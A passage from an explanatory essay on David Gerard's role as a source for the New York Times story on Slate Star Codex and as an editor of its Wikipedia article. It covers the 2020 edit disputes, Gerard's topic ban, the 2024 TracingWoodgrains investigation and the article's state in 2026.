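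The comparison is imperfect because Gerard's material suited the story that Metz eventually wrote and Aaronson's did not, so Gerard's may well have had far more effect for the same effort. The refusals to talk to Metz probably helped Gerard too, since a reporter who cannot get supporters to talk will hear more from critics, whatever he intended at the start. But in both cases Metz and his editors chose what to use.

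The remaining question is whether Gerard influenced the article's general direction. Metz had promised Alexander a mostly positive piece, which Reason understood to be about the early warnings on COVID-19, but it never appeared. A commenter on ZMD's interview recalled speaking to Metz in 2020 "before he pivoted the story to be about Scott". Metz may have described the piece generously to get interviews, as reporters sometimes do. But if he did change his mind, Gerard is one of several possible reasons.

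Metz was clearly weighing a charge that Gerard and other critics had made for years, that the blog was a gateway to extremism. It came up in his talk with Piper and in many conversations with Aaronson, so he did at least put it to people who would argue the other side. Neither Piper nor Aaronson gives dates, so it is unclear whether Metz took up the question before or after he heard from Gerard.

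Metz's own account suggests that the takedown caused the change. He told ZMD that he had wanted an ordinary conversation from the beginning, and that the situation "quickly spiraled out of control". The takedown gave him a new subject and a reason to ask what Alexander was afraid of. Gerard had no part in raising that question, but it made his notes much more useful to Metz. They would have been little use for a feature about people who saw the pandemic coming.

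## What did Gerard do on the Wikipedia article, and why was he barred from the subject?

While the Times was preparing its story, Gerard was the most active editor of Wikipedia's article on Slate Star Codex. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to summarize what newspapers, books and journals have already published, and Gerard was helping the Times write a story that the article would summarize. He was also an administrator, so he could lock pages and block users, but administrators have no extra say over what an article contains.

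### The rules

Wikipedia's editors must support what they write with reliable sources, meaning publications with a reputation for checking facts. A subject should have its own article only if several independent publications of this kind have discussed it in some depth. A passing mention is not enough, but it can support a fact in an existing article, and editors then argue about whether the fact is important enough to include.

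The rules are stricter for material about living people. Editors must remove a contentious claim at once if its source is poor. They may give a person's full name if reliable sources have published it widely, or if the person evidently doesn't mind. If a private person has deliberately concealed a name, editors should usually leave it out.

A conflict of interest arises from an editor's relationships outside Wikipedia, which can be personal as well as financial. Editors with a conflict should propose changes on the talk page, where contributors discuss the article, and let others decide whether to make them. Under the policy on living people, an editor in a significant dispute with someone, on Wikipedia or elsewhere, should not edit material about that person.

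### The disputes of 2020

Gerard began removing passing mentions of the blog from the Wikipedia article on 23 June 2020, the day after Alexander took the blog down. He thought the article was premature. That was a respectable position in June, when much of the new coverage concerned a single event and nobody knew whether interest would last. It became harder to defend on 9 July, when The New Yorker published a long article on the blog and its readers.

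Passing mentions are poor evidence that a subject deserves an article, so policy supported Gerard on that point. But they can be adequate evidence that an essay caught on or that a writer admired the blog. Removing them also makes the quarrel with the Times a larger share of the page, so the blog looks more like a brief news story.

The argument over the Springer book was harder to settle. Gerard insisted on citing its reprint of one of Alexander's posts, which gave Alexander's surname. Springer is a reputable academic publisher, and the reprint is some evidence that people outside the blog's circle took the post seriously. But one reprint did not amount to wide publication, and Alexander had just deleted his blog to keep the name out of a newspaper. Under the rule on concealed names, that was a good reason to wait.

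Gerard said he did not use the surname on Wikipedia while it was in dispute. As with his CoinDesk post, this restraint deserves some credit but did little to protect Alexander, because anyone who followed the citation would find the name.

Gerard also restored a line, sourced to National Review, about ethnic groups and IQ. Wikipedia's editors have never agreed on how reliable National Review is, and they usually treat it as a partisan magazine whose claims need attribution. But it had covered the blog's takedown, so it was a better source than an article that mentioned the blog once. As a conservative magazine that had criticized the Times over Alexander's name, it also had no obvious reason to smear him. The harder question was how much space the subject deserved on a short page about a wide-ranging blog. An editor who removes small mentions of the blog's other subjects while restoring a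 line on this one changes the overall picture of the blog, even if he can defend each edit separately.

In August 2020 several editors backed Gerard, including one who described himself as a fan of Alexander. Their support is good evidence that Gerard's reading of the rules was reasonable, since at least one of them had no wish to see Alexander embarrassed. That same month, an editor described Gerard as a source for the Times. From then on, his colleagues had to consider both whether his edits followed policy and whether he should be the person making them.

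### The fight over "steps"

In February 2021 editors fought over whether to include a few words saying that Alexander had taken steps before he published his own name. He had first arranged to leave the job he was afraid of losing. Without that context, readers would learn only that he deleted his website to hide his surname and then announced it himself seven months later, which makes his original fear look exaggerated or insincere.

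The obvious source for Alexander's resignation was his own account in *Still Alive*. Wikipedia's editors distrust self-published writing, but they allow people to be sources about themselves if the claims are not unduly self-serving and do not concern anyone else. The resignation was an ordinary fact about Alexander's own life, though an editor could argue that the claim was self-serving because it made his conduct look more consistent. Editors could attribute the claim to him with the words "Alexander wrote that".

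### The conflict-of-interest case

Gerard's critics said he had a conflict of interest because he had a known personal dispute with Alexander and was a source for a newspaper story that he was editing about. His defenders correctly replied that Wikipedia's rule doesn't treat strong opinions alone as a conflict of interest. If Wikipedia barred everyone who had strong opinions about a subject, it would lose many of its most knowledgeable editors, and Alexander's admirers would have had to leave the page too.

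However, the reply does not address either ground. Gerard did not just have an opinion about Alexander; he had quarreled with him directly, and had warned his own blog's readers to allow for that. If they needed the warning, Wikipedia's readers needed it more, because its articles have no byline.

Wikipedia editors may properly talk to journalists, and Gerard had done so for years as the site's press contact in Britain. But Wikipedia treats newspapers as independent of Wikipedia's editors. If an editor gives a reporter a claim and the newspaper prints it, the editor can then cite the newspaper, and other editors will take it for outside confirmation. Even if the newspaper checked the claim thoroughly and the claim is true, the editor has a personal stake in how much weight the story gets, and other editors can't allow for that stake unless they know about it.

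A conflict of interest depends on an editor's position, so someone can have one and still make accurate edits that follow every other rule. The editors who supported Gerard in August had shown that his edits were defensible. That was his best defense, but it did not settle whether he was the right person to make them, and his boasts after the Times published its article made it much harder to argue that he was.

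In 2021 Wikipedia's editors voted to impose a topic ban, which barred Gerard from editing about Alexander and his blog. Unless editors specify otherwise, a topic ban covers every page broadly related to the subject, including talk pages, and any passage about the subject in other articles. Gerard could therefore no longer argue for changes on the talk page of the blog's article, as editors with a conflict of interest usually can. The main exceptions are removing obvious vandalism and appealing the ban. Such bans normally last until other editors agree to lift them.

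The ban did not cost Gerard his position. He was still an administrator in July 2024, when TracingWoodgrains published *Reliable Sources*.

### The 2024 investigation

TracingWoodgrains worked mainly from public material: Gerard's Wikipedia edits, the arguments around them and his old comments on other sites. Wikipedia keeps nearly every version of every article and attaches a username to each change, so readers can check what Gerard added or removed. But much of the investigation is about his motives, which readers can't check in the same way.

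TracingWoodgrains admitted to being a close but not neutral onlooker, but the introduction to the LessWrong version went further, calling Gerard one of the "longest-standing malicious critics" of the rationalists and of effective altruism, a related movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. "Malicious" is a conclusion about motive, and it appeared before any of the evidence.

The investigation covers much more than Alexander. In 2017 Wikipedia's editors banned most citations of the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, for poor fact-checking and fabrication. TracingWoodgrains argues that editors have since fought intensely but quietly over which other outlets to ban. An editor who gets an opponent's sources declared unreliable wins many arguments over individual sentences in advance. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard and others then removed even opinions and film reviews from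 the disfavored outlets.

That account explains little of what happened on the SSC page, though it may be a fair description of how power works on Wikipedia. The arguments there were mostly about how much coverage of the blog a source had to contain and which facts about Alexander belonged on the page, and nobody needed to ban an outlet to win them. The investigation's claim that Gerard helped writers produce articles that Wikipedia could later cite fits this case better.

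The topic ban is the strongest evidence for TracingWoodgrains's case on this point, because Wikipedia's own editors imposed it. But it is also evidence that Gerard could not do as he liked. Other editors challenged him on the talk page in 2020, identified him as a source for the Times, and banned him from the subject the following year. They were slow to act, since the rule on personal disputes already applied in June 2020. Gerard also had some support that August, including from someone who liked Alexander's work but still thought Gerard had the better argument.

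### The article in 2026

Most of the old disputes have since gone against Gerard. The article now includes the kind of small mentions he used to remove, such as a 2017 survey in which the blog ranked fourth among the ways people first heard of effective altruism, and a compliment from the economist Tyler Cowen. It also explains several terms Alexander coined, including "Lizardman's Constant", his name for the roughly 4% of poll answers that are not sincere.

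Alexander's full name appears near the top of the article, which stopped being controversial once he had published it himself. Further down, the article says that he left off his surname for safety and privacy, and that he had already published material from the blog academically under his real name. Gerard had made that second point about the Springer book, and it is the one he has most clearly won, although the article now cites the Times for it. Metz could easily have learned of the reprint without Gerard.

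The article also includes the disputed "steps". Editors attribute them to Alexander, who said he left his job and "took measures" before he was ready to make his name public. The line about ethnic groups and IQ is gone. The article still cites National Review for Hoonhout's complaint that the Times applied its rules on names inconsistently, and for Alexander's report that Metz had said using real names was newspaper policy.

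The Wikipedia article cites the Times story six times, for uncontroversial matters such as Sam Altman's praise and the fact that Alexander is a psychiatrist. It covers at some length why people objected to the Times printing Alexander's full name, but its account of the affair stops at the story's publication. It leaves out what Metz wrote about Charles Murray, feminism and the far right, as well as Alexander's reply explaining why he thought the story was unfair. Gerard could fairly complain about that omission.
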